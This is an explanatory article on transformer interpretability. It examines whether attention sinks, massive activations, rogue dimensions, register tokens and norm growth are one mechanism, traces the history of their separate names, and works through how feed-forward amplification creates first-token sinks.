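# When separately named interpretability phenomena are the same mechanism: attention sinks, massive activations, rogue dimensions, register tokens and norm growth

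## What are the five phenomena, and where in a transformer do they appear?

The transformer is the neural-network design behind nearly all current language models and many image models. Interpretability researchers study what the numbers inside such a network do. Between 2019 and 2024, groups working on different problems kept finding numbers far larger than their neighbours, or words that drew more of a model's attention than their meaning could justify. They gave these findings separate names: attention sinks, massive activations, rogue dimensions, register tokens and norm growth. Later papers argue that several of these names refer to one mechanism. Judging that claim requires knowing what each name refers to, and the five names refer to different kinds of things.

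### The parts of a transformer

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Many models also put a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token before the text. Vision transformers split an image into small square patches, and each patch is a token. Both kinds of model turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each position in the list is a channel, which papers also call a dimension or feature. The smallest GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 768 channels, and larger models have thousands.

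The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens, and the feed-forward block works on each token separately. Neither block overwrites the vector it receives. It computes an output and adds it on. The running vector that collects these additions is the residual stream. If H_i stands for the vectors of all tokens before block i, and F_i for what that block computes, then

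H_(i+1) = H_i + F_i(Norm(H_i))

Each block adds its output to the stream, so a large number that one block writes stays there unless a later block writes the opposite number, as *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* explains (Shangwen Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026).

"Norm" in the formula stands for normalisation, which brings a token's vector to a standard size before a block reads it. The length of a vector, confusingly also called its norm and written ‖h‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The common variant RMSNorm divides by that length and multiplies by the square root of the number of channels, d:

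RMSNorm(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖

Normalisation divides every channel in a vector by the same number, so one very large value shrinks all the others. Models usually then multiply each channel by a learned scale. In the usual design, called pre-norm, each block reads a normalised copy of the residual stream. The stream itself is not normalised, and the design doesn't limit how large its values can get.

The residual stream at a given depth can be pictured as a table with one row per token, one column per channel, and a single number in each cell. Each row belongs to a particular token, but the choice of columns is in theory arbitrary. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) point out in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that one could change the coordinate system, adjust the weights to match, and get a model that computes exactly the same function. A random rotation would spread a large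 value in one column over all d columns, with roughly 1/√d of its size in each. In a model with 4,096 channels, a value of 900 would become about 14 per channel. The row's length and the attention it receives would stay the same. Long rows can therefore exist in any coordinate system, but large cells and large columns depend on the one the model uses, which is why theorists did not expect them.

### Why attention has to go somewhere

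An attention block consists of many heads that work in parallel. From each token's normalised vector, a head computes three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the head compares that token's query with the keys of the tokens it can see. In most text models these are the token itself and everything before it, because a causal mask hides the rest. Each comparison is a dot product, scaled by a constant, and yields one number, the logit. Softmax then turns the logits into weights:

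weight of token j = e^(logit of j) / (sum of e^(logit) over all visible tokens)

The head multiplies each value vector by its attention weight, adds up the results, and multiplies the sum by another matrix before adding it to the residual stream.

Softmax weights are positive and sum to one, so a head must attend to something. Suppose a head matches closing brackets to opening ones, and the text has no brackets. All 100 visible tokens might then get a logit of −4. Only differences between logits affect the weights, so each token receives 1% of the attention, just as it would if every logit were +4. The head then writes the average of 100 unrelated value vectors into the residual stream.

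If one of the 100 tokens now has a logit of 2 while the other 99 stay at −4, that token gets about 80% of the attention and each of the others gets about 0.2%. The exponentials are e² ≈ 7.39 for that token and 99 × e⁻⁴ ≈ 1.81 for the others combined, and 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.81) ≈ 0.80. If that token's value vector is close to zero, most of the head's output vanishes and the head is more or less switched off.

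This is roughly the account in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023), which argues that unneeded attention has to go somewhere and that the first tokens are convenient because nearly every later token can attend to them. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) supports this account with two findings. In Meta's LLaMA3-8B, the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens. Sinks also did not form in models of up to a billion parameters trained with unnormalised sigmoid attention instead of softmax, which removes the requirement that attention weights sum to one.

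### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention although it carries little relevant content. In the table, it is a property of a row. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* that high attention alone does not make a token a sink, since a token may attract attention because it is useful.

Xiao and colleagues tested the "little content" half by running LLaMA2-13B on a long book. With only the most recent 1,024 tokens in memory, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 5,158. Keeping the book's first four tokens in memory lowered it to 5.40. Replacing those tokens with four line breaks gave 5.60, so their content hardly mattered.

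The usual detector, the sink rate, measures only whether a token receives a large share of attention. Gu and colleagues' version averages the attention that a given token receives from itself and every later token in each head. The sink rate is the percentage of heads, across all layers, where this average exceeds 0.3. For the first token, it was 92.47% in LLaMA2-7B (about 947 of 1,024 heads), 99.02% in LLaMA3-8B and 77.00% in GPT2-XL.

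Gu and colleagues acknowledge that no principle fixes the threshold at 0.3. They wanted it to be strict without being too sensitive to the length of the text, but they still had to hold the length constant at 64 tokens. Length matters because each added token competes for attention. In the example above, a logit of 2 gets 80% of the attention against 99 logits of −4, but it would get only 29% against 999 of them. The exact threshold seems to matter little. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) found the same main trends at every setting from 0.2 to 0.5.

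The choice of formula causes more problems. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) also uses 0.3, but divides by the length of the whole sequence, including the early tokens that cannot see the candidate. This changes nothing for the first token, but a token in the last 30% of a text can never reach 0.3, even if every later token attends only to it.

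Su and colleagues define a sink differently, as a token whose total received attention exceeds the average token's total by a large factor, for instance 1,000. Each query's attention weights sum to one, so the average total is exactly 1 and no token's total can exceed the number of tokens. With a factor of 1,000, a 64-token text therefore cannot contain a sink. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025), which studies models that do not write strictly from left to right, uses a cutoff of 3 on a different scale, chosen because it excludes at least 96% of tokens. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) needs a separate measure for OpenAI's GPT-OSS, because that model has a built-in learned sink that is not a token of the text. Because the measures differ, sink rates from different papers can't be compared without checking how each was calculated.

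Sinks start in the early layers. In LLaMA2-7B, Xiao and colleagues saw mostly local attention in the bottom two layers and heavy attention to the first token in all the layers above.

### Massive activations and rogue dimensions

A massive activation is a single cell, the value of one channel at one token. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Mingjie Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) count a value as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in the same table. They call this definition loose. At one layer of LLaMA2-7B, the median was 0.2, so the threshold was about 200. The four largest values, from 2,622 down to 477, passed, and the fifth, 157, did not. In a short input, at most four of some 40,000 cells were massive. They were in channels 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appeared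 abruptly in the output of layer 2 and kept nearly the same values until layer 30 of 32.

A rogue dimension is a channel with unusually large values across most tokens. Two groups of researchers measure it differently. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), who coined the term in *All Bark and No Bite*, set no cutoff and measure how much each channel contributes to cosine similarity, which is how closely two vectors point in the same direction. In layers 10 and 11 of the 12-layer language model XLNet, one of the 768 channels accounted for about 99% of the average similarity between randomly chosen words. In the final layer, channel 667 had a mean value of 180, while the other channels averaged about −0.08.

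Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) needed a more precise rule in *LLM.int8()* because they wanted to store models in 8-bit numbers, and channels with large values made the rounding less accurate. They call a channel an outlier feature if it reaches a magnitude of at least 6.0 in at least 25% of layers and at 6% or more of the tokens. They chose 6.0 because rounding stopped hurting the model once they kept all channels with values that large at higher precision, and they tuned the two percentages so that their smallest model had exactly one outlier feature. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a 2,048-token text produced about 150,000 outlier values, which appeared in every layer but in only six channels.

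A value of 6 also means something different in Dettmers and colleagues' *LLM.int8()* than in the work of Mingjie Sun and colleagues, who measure the residual stream itself. *LLM.int8()* measures the vectors that enter the attention projections and the first half of the feed-forward block, and in a pre-norm model most of these have already been normalised. Elhage and colleagues drop the percentage requirements and call any single value above 6 in the residual stream an outlier. They find 20 to 60 affected channels in a typical layer of a small model, whereas the full *LLM.int8()* criterion yields at most seven channels in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

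### Register tokens and norm growth

Register tokens are a remedy, and the phenomenon they address is patch vectors with extreme norms. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) noticed that DINOv2, an image model from Meta, produced a few patch vectors about ten times as long as the rest, mostly in plain background areas. These vectors separate from the others around layer 15 of 40. They disappeared when the researchers added extra learned tokens, called registers, to the input and discarded them at the output.

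Darcet and colleagues classed patches with a norm above 150 as artefacts, which caught 2.37% of patches. Most of the others had norms between 0 and 100, so the gap was easy to see, but the team chose the cutoff by hand and note that it can vary between models. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) instead takes the top 2% of norms in each model, which is easier to apply across models. But even a model with no artefacts has a top 2%, so this rule can be used to describe the longest vectors, not to show that anything is wrong with them.

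Norm growth has no threshold because the name refers to two trends, one over depth and one over training time. Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual Stream Norms Grow Exponentially over the Forward Pass*, found that in GPT2-XL the norm of a typical row increases by about 4.5% per layer between layers 5 and 41, or nearly fivefold in total. The BOS row does not follow this curve. Its norm rises sharply at first, and they left it out of their averages. The trend over training time concerns the model's weights, which are not in the table. Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, documented that the weights get larger as training goes on.

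### The criteria on one small table

This invented example uses a text of 100 tokens in a model with only six channels. The table shows the activations of the first five tokens at a middle layer, and the other 95 rows resemble the last four shown. The final column gives the average attention each token receives in one head, assuming every query produces the logits from the earlier example, 2 for BOS and −4 for every other token.

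| Token | Ch. 1 | Ch. 2 | Ch. 3 | Ch. 4 | Ch. 5 | Ch. 6 | Norm of row | Average attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 0.1 | −0.3 | 900 | 0.2 | 2.0 | −0.1 | 900.0 | 0.89 |
| The | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 9.0 | −0.6 | 9.0 | 0.002 |
| cat | −0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 8.0 | 0.2 | 8.1 | 0.002 |
| sat | 0.2 | −0.6 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 0.3 | 10.0 | 0.002 |
| (full stop) | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 9.0 | 0.4 | 9.0 | 0.002 |

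The median magnitude is 0.4, so a massive activation has to reach about 400, or 1,000 times the median. Only the entry with magnitude 900 does. The entries in channel 5 are at most 25 times the median.

Channel 5 is the outlier feature. It exceeds 6 at 99 of 100 tokens, and it meets the full criterion if the same is true in at least 8 layers of a 32-layer model. Channel 3 has a value 90 times larger than any in channel 5, but it doesn't qualify because it is large at only 1% of tokens and the minimum is 6%. Channel 5 is also a rogue dimension because it dominates cosine similarity. The rows for "The" and "cat" have a similarity of 0.98 with channel 5 and −0.45 without it.

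A norm cutoff of 150, taken from the vision work, selects the BOS row. The attention threshold of 0.3 also selects it for this one head, but calculating the sink rate would require the attention column for every head in the model. Measuring norm growth requires a second table from a later layer. At GPT2-XL's growth rate, the "cat" row would have a norm of 8.4 one layer later.

BOS now meets three criteria, and part of that agreement follows from arithmetic. A cell of 900 guarantees a row norm of at least 900, so we don't need an experiment to link massive activations with long rows. But a long row need not contain a massive activation, since a row with 14 in each of 4,096 channels has a norm of 896. Neither the cell of 900 nor the attention weight of 0.89 guarantees the other. The attention weight depends on how the learned query and key weights transform the row, and we have to test by experiment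 whether they respond to the large cell.

### What "the same" can mean

A paper that reports two of these phenomena as the same may mean that they occur in the same place, share a cause, or serve the same function.

Shared location is the easiest connection to show. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) plots the attention sink at the first token and the norm of that token in Qwen3-4B, a model from Alibaba. The sink becomes prominent after layer 7, where the norm jumps. This suggests a link, but two unrelated effects might both appear at the first token because its position is unusual. Under the causal mask, it can attend only to itself, while every other token can attend to it. It also matters how finely one looks. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports massive activations at the first token in channels 1806 and 1423 of the much larger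 Qwen3-235B. Channel 1423 was also large at most other tokens, so its massive activation lies in a rogue dimension. The paper does not report the same pattern for channel 1806.

That the phenomena share a cause is a stronger claim, and testing it requires removing the supposed cause to see whether the other phenomena disappear too. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues, for example, trace both attention sinks and "compression valleys" (middle layers in which the tokens' vectors collapse towards a few directions) to massive activations. Even if they are right, massive activations are still distinct from their effects, which may have other causes in other models.

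Phenomena that appear in different places can still serve the same function. Qiu and colleagues compare attention sinks, which are rows, with rogue dimensions, which are columns and which they rename "residual sinks". They argue that both work through a shared divisor. A large logit increases the sum in softmax, which scales down the weights of all other tokens. A large channel increases the vector length in RMSNorm, which scales down all other channels. Shangwen Sun and colleagues argue that massive activations and attention sinks serve different functions, even though they usually fall on the same tokens. In their account, massive activations act as something like fixed parameters for the whole network, while sinks adjust the output of individual heads.

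## How did they come to have separate names?

Xiao and colleagues introduced the term "attention sink" in September 2023. Researchers had described the same behaviour four years earlier under at least three other names. They wanted to know what language models had learned about grammar, and attention that piled up on one uninformative token was a nuisance.

### 2019: attention that hid the grammar

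BERT, which Google released in 2018, reads a whole text at once instead of from left to right. Its input includes a classification token at the start and a separator token after each passage. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) searched BERT's 144 attention heads for grammatical relations and found several. In one head, 86.8% of direct objects attended most to their verb. But in layers 6 to 10, more than half of the attention went to the separators. A typical input had 128 tokens, two of them separators, so evenly spread attention would have given the separators less than 2% in total.

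Clark and colleagues suggested that heads attend to the separator when they have nothing to do. They called this a "no-op", a programmer's term for an instruction that does nothing. In the direct-object head, for example, most words that weren't nouns attended to the separator. From layer 5 upwards, small changes in attention to the separator barely affected BERT's predictions, which fits this explanation. The separators probably weren't collecting information about the passage for other heads to use, because they gave over 90% of their attention to themselves and each other. When Clark and colleagues scored the heads on grammar, they ignored both special tokens.

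GPT-2 behaved similarly. Vig (2019), in *Visualizing Attention in Transformer-Based Language Representation Models*, displayed its attention heads side by side and saw that many put all their attention on the first token. Vig called this a "null pattern", guessed that it appears when the text lacks whatever the head responds to, and suggested giving models a dedicated null position. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, then measured the pattern on Wikipedia sentences and found that 57% of attention went to the first token on average, and more than 97% in some heads. They called it "null attention" and removed it from the data before studying grammar. Their paper and Clark and colleagues' paper appeared at the same workshop in 2019.

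In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) sorted attention heads by the shape of their attention maps. A token that every other token attends to produces a vertical stripe. Almost all the stripes came from the separator and classification tokens, though the researchers had expected some to mark meaningful words, such as nouns or negations. They were interested in the repetition across heads. Many heads had the same pattern, and disabling some of them even improved BERT's scores, so they concluded that the model had more heads than it needed.

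Three of the same researchers reviewed the field a year later in *A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020). They discussed the two BERT findings together and wrote that the functions of special tokens were not yet well understood. They also warned that many studies left these tokens out, and that conclusions from the remaining attention would be unreliable if attention to the special tokens mattered when the model ran.

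### 2020 to 2022: channels that spoiled other work

Researchers found large channels separately, in studies of word vectors and model compression. In *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (2020), Luo, Kulmizev and Mao reported them in BERT and RoBERTa and attributed them to position embeddings, the vectors that encode each token's position in the text.

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, came across the same kind of channel while studying pruning, which makes a model smaller by deleting weights. Setting 48 of BERT's 110 million parameters to zero, all of them in two channels, raised the model's loss (its average prediction error) from 2.30 to 4.53, although other researchers had found BERT robust to pruning. Deleting 48 parameters from other channels left the loss at 2.31. Because pruning acts on weights, the team identified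 these "outlier dimensions" by their weights in the normalisation step at the end of each layer.

Timkey and van Schijndel wanted to fix a different problem, which was that a few channels dominated the cosine similarity scores linguists used to compare the meanings of words. They explicitly left the cause for others to investigate, but they did report that the rogue dimensions responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the text. Mingjie Sun and colleagues later found massive activations on the same kinds of token in LLaMA2-7B.

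A second paper at the same 2021 conference, *Understanding and Overcoming the Challenges of Efficient Transformer Quantization*, connected the outliers to attention. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort were working on quantisation, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits. An 8-bit number has 256 possible values, which are about 0.008 apart when spread evenly from −1 to 1. If a single outlier stretches the range to ±60, the gap grows to 0.47 and most ordinary values round to zero or close to it. The main part of the paper deals with this rounding problem, but in an appendix the researchers asked why the outliers exist. In one head in BERT's 11th layer, they saw that most tokens attended to the separator, and that only a few channels determined this. Citing the no-op explanation from 2019, they proposed that the outliers help heads attend to the separator.

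This was the core of the later unifying argument, but they presented it as a hypothesis and illustrated it with one head. They did not remove the outliers to see whether the attention pattern disappeared.

Dettmers and colleagues also worked on quantisation, in much larger models. They worried that the outliers might come from a software bug, so they checked models trained in three frameworks and ran them in two inference frameworks.

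Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, did disable BERT's two outlier dimensions, and the vertical stripes in layer 10 vanished for the one input they showed. On 1,500 further texts, they measured correlations instead. In the middle layers, tokens with larger values in those two dimensions tended to receive more attention, while randomly chosen dimensions showed no such relationship.

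The researchers thought the outliers arose because some tokens are far more frequent than others. To test this, they trained small BERT models on altered text. In one version, they replaced half the occurrences of common tokens with rare ones. Removing the worst outlier from the model trained on this version lowered its score by 2.4 percentage points on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, compared with 12.7 points for a model trained on ordinary sentences. The model trained on altered text was also worse before the outlier was removed, and the researchers acknowledged that this could explain part of the difference.

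By the end of 2022, two papers had linked outlier channels to heavy attention on special tokens. One explained the outliers by what attention heads need, and the other by word frequency.

### 2023 and 2024: the names that stuck

Most of the current names date from a few months in 2023. In May, Heimersheim and Turner posted about residual stream norm growth on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. They had noticed the pattern in GPT-2 and wanted to understand it, though no product or benchmark depended on the answer.

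In June 2023, Bondarenko and colleagues returned to their old question in *Quantizable Transformers*. They now argued that large outliers arise when attention heads learn to leave the residual stream unchanged, because of how softmax, residual connections and normalisation interact. A month later, in his blog post *Attention Is Off by One*, Evan Miller also attributed the outliers to softmax and proposed a small change to its formula.

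Xiao and colleagues wanted chatbots to handle conversations of unlimited length. Dropping the oldest tokens to save memory ruined the model's predictions, so the team measured how much attention the first tokens received and what happened when they were removed. The grammar researchers had filtered out these heavily attended tokens, but for this purpose they were the most important ones in the text.

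The results can be reconciled with Clark and colleagues' finding that small changes in attention to the separator hardly mattered. If a sink's value vector is close to zero, slightly changing the attention it receives barely alters the head's output. But removing the sink altogether removes its share of the softmax denominator, so every other token's weight goes up. In a head that gives 80% of its attention to the sink, the other weights become five times as large.

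Darcet and colleagues posted their paper on registers the same month. They wanted clean image features for tasks such as finding objects, but the patches with extreme norms appeared as specks in the model's attention maps. In an appendix, Xiao and colleagues called registers analogous to attention sinks, while noting that Darcet and colleagues believed the unusual patches stored information about the whole image.

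Mingjie Sun and colleagues named massive activations while trying to understand how language models work internally. They argued that these activations cause attention to concentrate on sink tokens. They extended the argument to registers and thanked Darcet for discussions, but they kept massive activations separate from outlier features.

Researchers have continued to add names. Qiu and colleagues' unified account added "residual sinks". *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) cites papers whose titles use "active-dormant attention heads", "extreme-token phenomena" and "dark signals". A dormant head has no function on a given input and attends mainly to a sink, much as Clark and colleagues had described. "Spike token" and "garbage head" are also in use.

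### Who cited whom

The reference lists show which connections the researchers acknowledged at the time. The table covers six of the papers, and a dash means no notable omission.

| Paper | Related work it cites | Related work missing from its references |
|---|---|---|
| Kovaleva and colleagues (2019) | A blog post by Vig | Clark and colleagues |
| Kovaleva and colleagues (2021) | Kovaleva and colleagues (2019), Luo and colleagues | Clark and colleagues |
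| Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) | Kovaleva and colleagues (2021), Luo and colleagues | Clark and colleagues, Kovaleva and colleagues (2019) |
| Puccetti and colleagues (2022) | Clark and colleagues, both papers by Kovaleva and colleagues, Luo and colleagues, Timkey and van Schijndel, Bondarenko and colleagues (2021), Dettmers and colleagues | – |
| Xiao and colleagues (2023) | Bondarenko and colleagues (2023), Miller, Darcet and colleagues | Vig, Clark and colleagues, both papers by Kovaleva and colleagues, Luo and colleagues, Timkey and van Schijndel, Bondarenko and colleagues (2021), Dettmers and colleagues, Puccetti and colleagues |
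| Mingjie Sun and colleagues (2024) | Clark and colleagues, both papers by Kovaleva and colleagues, Timkey and van Schijndel, both papers by Bondarenko and colleagues, Dettmers and colleagues, Heimersheim and Turner, Miller, Xiao and colleagues, Darcet and colleagues | Luo and colleagues, Puccetti and colleagues |

The omission of Clark and colleagues from the first row is easy to excuse because the two papers came out only two months apart. The largest omission is in the paper that named attention sinks. An appendix to its revised version reports that BERT attends heavily to the separator and presents this as a new finding, without citing Clark and colleagues.

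Mingjie Sun and colleagues corrected most of these omissions, but they credited Xiao and colleagues with finding the heavy attention to the first token, which Vig and Belinkov had measured in 2019. They also left out Puccetti and colleagues, who had already disabled large channels and seen the attention pattern disappear.

Authors may know about work they don't cite. Mike Lewis of Meta co-wrote both *LLM.int8()* and the attention-sink paper, but the second doesn't cite the first. Guangxuan Xiao, another of its authors, had also worked on quantisation outliers, and the paper does cite that work. So at least two of its authors knew about large activations. They may have thought outlier features weren't relevant to a paper about long conversations, or they may have run out of space.

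### Explanations for the separate names

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961, in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery*, that several people independently making the same discovery is the usual pattern in science, and that discoveries with a single discoverer are the ones that need explaining. He and Elinor Barber had examined 264 cases of multiple discovery. Several findings covered here were nearly simultaneous in this way: heavy attention to special tokens in 2019, outlier channels in 2020 and 2021, and sinks and registers in September 2023. But Merton's argument applies only if the groups found the same thing. They clearly did for null attention and attention sinks, which both describe heavy attention to the first token, but this is much less clear for rogue dimensions and massive activations.

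Divisions between research communities are another possible explanation. *Mechanistic?*, a 2024 paper by Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, describes a cultural split between researchers who had long studied language models within natural language processing (NLP) and a newer mechanistic interpretability community with roots in AI safety. This split could help explain why norm growth first appeared on a forum, outside the conferences where related work was published. It can't explain most of the earlier gaps, because nearly all the papers from 2019 to 2022 came from NLP, and even researchers who knew two of the findings did not connect them at first. Kovaleva, Rogers and Rumshisky co-wrote both the 2019 paper on vertical stripes and the 2021 paper on outlier dimensions, but the 2021 paper cites the 2019 one only on redundancy and retraining. Rogers helped connect the outliers to the stripes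 a year later, in the paper with Puccetti.

NLP researchers also tend to cite recent work. In *Forgotten Knowledge* (2023), Janvijay Singh and colleagues examined about 71,500 papers and found that around 62% of citations went to work from the previous five years, and only about 17% to work more than ten years old. A 2020 study by Marcel Bollmann and Desmond Elliott found that citations had shifted towards newer papers during the 2010s, but that the rate at which authors cited papers more than 15 years old had stayed fairly stable. Neither result explains the omissions here, because the papers on BERT and GPT-2 were only four years old when Xiao and colleagues wrote about attention sinks, within the period from which most citations come.

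The best-supported explanation is that each group measured what its own problem required. Vig and Belinkov removed attention to the first token because they were studying grammar, Kovaleva and colleagues looked at weights because they were pruning them, and Dettmers and colleagues set a threshold at the point where rounding began to do harm. Bondarenko and colleagues still found a connection between the phenomena while working on quantisation, but their rounding methods did not depend on it, and they put it in an appendix.

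Other explanations are plausible but conjectural. Researchers working on Llama in 2023 may have regarded findings about BERT as out of date. The different names may also have made related papers hard to find, since a search for "attention sink" would not turn up a paper about "null attention", but nobody has documented what the authors searched for. The 2023 name now influences how researchers describe the field's history. Su and colleagues survey more than 210 studies and include the behaviour of BERT's separator, but they date the first formal identification of attention sinks to Xiao and colleagues, and their chart of the field's growth starts in 2023.

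## How does a massive activation make a token an attention sink?

In a typical pre-norm language model, an early feed-forward block writes a few enormous values into the first token's row of the residual stream. Normalisation then shrinks everything else in that row, leaving almost the same vector whatever the token was. Many attention heads attend to that vector by default. Shangwen Sun and colleagues worked out most of these steps on LLaMA2-7B, and other groups have tested parts of the pathway by altering a model's activations while it runs. Models can also form sinks without this pathway.

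### How the first token stands out

Because the first token can attend only to itself, its attention weight is 1 in every head, whatever its query and key are. Only the value and output matrices, W_V and W_O, still matter. If h̃ is the token's normalised vector, the attention block's output is

F_attn(h̃) = W_VOᵀ h̃, where W_VO = sum over heads of W_V W_O

W_VO contains only trained weights, so attention applies the same linear map to the first token of every prompt. Every later token receives a mixture of value vectors that depends on the text.

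Mixing makes the output shorter, because the parts in which the value vectors differ partly cancel. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* estimates the effect with a simplified model. All value vectors have length 1 and share a component of size α in one common direction, and the rest of each vector points in a random direction. If p_i is the attention weight on token i, the expected squared length of the output is

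α² + (1 − α²) · Σ p_i²

For the first token, the sum and the output length are both 1. A token that spreads its attention evenly over 64 tokens has a sum of 1/64 and, with α = 0.5, an output length of about 0.51. The measured drop in LLaMA3.1-8B without a BOS token is smaller. The average length of the first attention block's output falls from 0.87 at the first position to 0.59 about 64 tokens later.

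Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, tested whether the lack of mixing is what singles out the first token. They changed LLaMA2-7B's mask so that the token at index 10 could also attend only to itself, and left the attention of later tokens alone. That token became a new sink. They also created a sink there without touching the mask, by pushing the token's attention output o away from the average value vector μ:

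o′ = μ + λ(o − μ)

The token received more attention as λ increased in μ + λ(o − μ), which scales the token's own component of the output o but leaves the shared part, μ, unchanged. Multiplying the whole output by λ, which also scales μ, did not produce a sink. A longer vector is therefore not enough. The token's own component apparently has to grow relative to what it shares with other tokens.

Li and colleagues describe the cause as high variance, but they measure variance across many inputs at the same position. A fixed BOS token has none, because its vector is the same every time, so they used random tokens instead. But BOS tokens do become sinks, and when a model processes one text, its later blocks can only use the vector they receive, not the variance across other texts.

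Repeated words provide a more natural test. If a text opens with the same word many times, each repetition averages identical value vectors, so attention gives it the same output as the first token. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in LLaMA2's middle layers these repetitions receive about as much attention as the first token of an ordinary sentence. It also identifies one neuron in the first feed-forward block that perfectly separates first tokens from later ones.

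### The amplifier

So far the first token's values are still of ordinary size. The extreme ones come from a feed-forward block, which in LLaMA-style models computes

F_ffn(h̃) = W_down · ( SiLU(W_gate h̃) ⊙ (W_up h̃) )

W_gate and W_up each turn the token's vector into a longer list of numbers, one per neuron. The symbol ⊙ means the block multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and W_down maps the products back to the channels of the residual stream. SiLU, the function x / (1 + e⁻ˣ), leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged (5 becomes 4.97) and brings large negative ones close to zero (−5 becomes −0.03).

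Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that SiLU hardly changes anything for the tokens that end up with massive activations. If we leave it out, each neuron multiplies two linear functions of the same vector, so the output in channel k is quadratic:

F_ffn(h̃)_k ≈ h̃ᵀ U_k h̃, where U_k = Σ_i W_down(k,i) · g_i u_iᵀ

Here g_i and u_i are the weights of neuron i in W_gate and W_up. Only the symmetric part of U_k affects the result, S_k = ½(U_k + U_kᵀ). In channels with massive activations, one eigenvalue of S_k, λ, is orders of magnitude larger than the others. Nearly all the output then depends on how well the token's vector lines up with the matching unit eigenvector, s:

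F_ffn(h̃)_k ≈ λ (sᵀh̃)² = λ · d · cos²(s, h̃)

The last step uses the fact that RMSNorm gives h̃ a length of √d, with the learned scale folded into the weights. The paper prints the final expression as λ√d · cos(s, h̃), which doesn't follow from the line before it because it is missing a square. With 4,096 channels and λ set to 1 for illustration, the squared expression gives 2,621 for a vector with a cosine of 0.8, whereas the printed one gives 51. A vector in a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.016, for which the squared expression gives about 1.

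The formula also gives the same output for a vector pointing in the opposite direction, but the real block would not, because the gate values would be negative and SiLU would shrink them to nearly zero.

A single neuron can produce this structure. If g_i = a·s and u_i = b·s, both sets of weights point in the same direction, and the neuron contributes W_down(k,i) · a · b · (sᵀh̃)² to channel k, so λ = W_down(k,i) · a · b. LLaMA2-7B comes close to this. Li and colleagues traced the amplification to neuron 7890 in the second layer, which has exceptionally large weights in both W_gate and W_up. Most of its output weights are near zero, but a few are large, including the one for channel 2533, where Mingjie Sun and colleagues had found massive activations.

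The affected channels always become large together and in nearly the same proportions because one neuron feeds them all. The ratio between two channels' values is therefore the ratio between two fixed weights. The same holds if several neurons share the direction s, which is closer to what Shangwen Sun and colleagues describe.

The quadratic design makes the jump abrupt, but a model can develop large values without it. When the same researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, the largest activation reached 3,818 with the standard feed-forward block and 688 with a single linear layer in its place. The linear version needed several layers to build them up.

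### One layer or several?

After a block writes a massive activation, the residual stream carries it through the middle blocks, which add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the affected channels. Near the end of the network, one or more blocks write values about as large as the massive activation but with the opposite sign, which returns the token's vector to an ordinary range. The table lists the layers where Shangwen Sun and colleagues found these events.

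| Model | Number of layers | Layers that write the values | Layers that cancel them |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 32 | 2 | 31 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 40 | 4 | 39, 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 4, 5 | 27, 28 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 5 | 45, 46, 47, 48 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 7 | 35, 36 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 7 | 40 |

Feed-forward blocks do all the writing in these models. Attention blocks take part in the cancelling in four of the six.

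Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, argue that massive activations originate in one layer, the Massive Emergence Layer, which is layer 7 in Qwen3-4B. They agree that the feed-forward block does most of the amplifying, but argue that the normalisation just before it also contributes. In layer 7, the first token's largest values fall on channels with large learned scales, so its normalised vector is much longer than other tokens'. This is compatible with the quadratic formula, where λ and s implicitly include the same effect.

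Shi and colleagues' ablations only partly support the division of labour. Removing the normalisation step made the massive activation much smaller but did not eliminate it. When they removed the layer's feed-forward block, large values still emerged in the middle layers and then faded. They conclude that the block generates and sustains massive activations, but this result also shows that other parts of the network can produce them temporarily.

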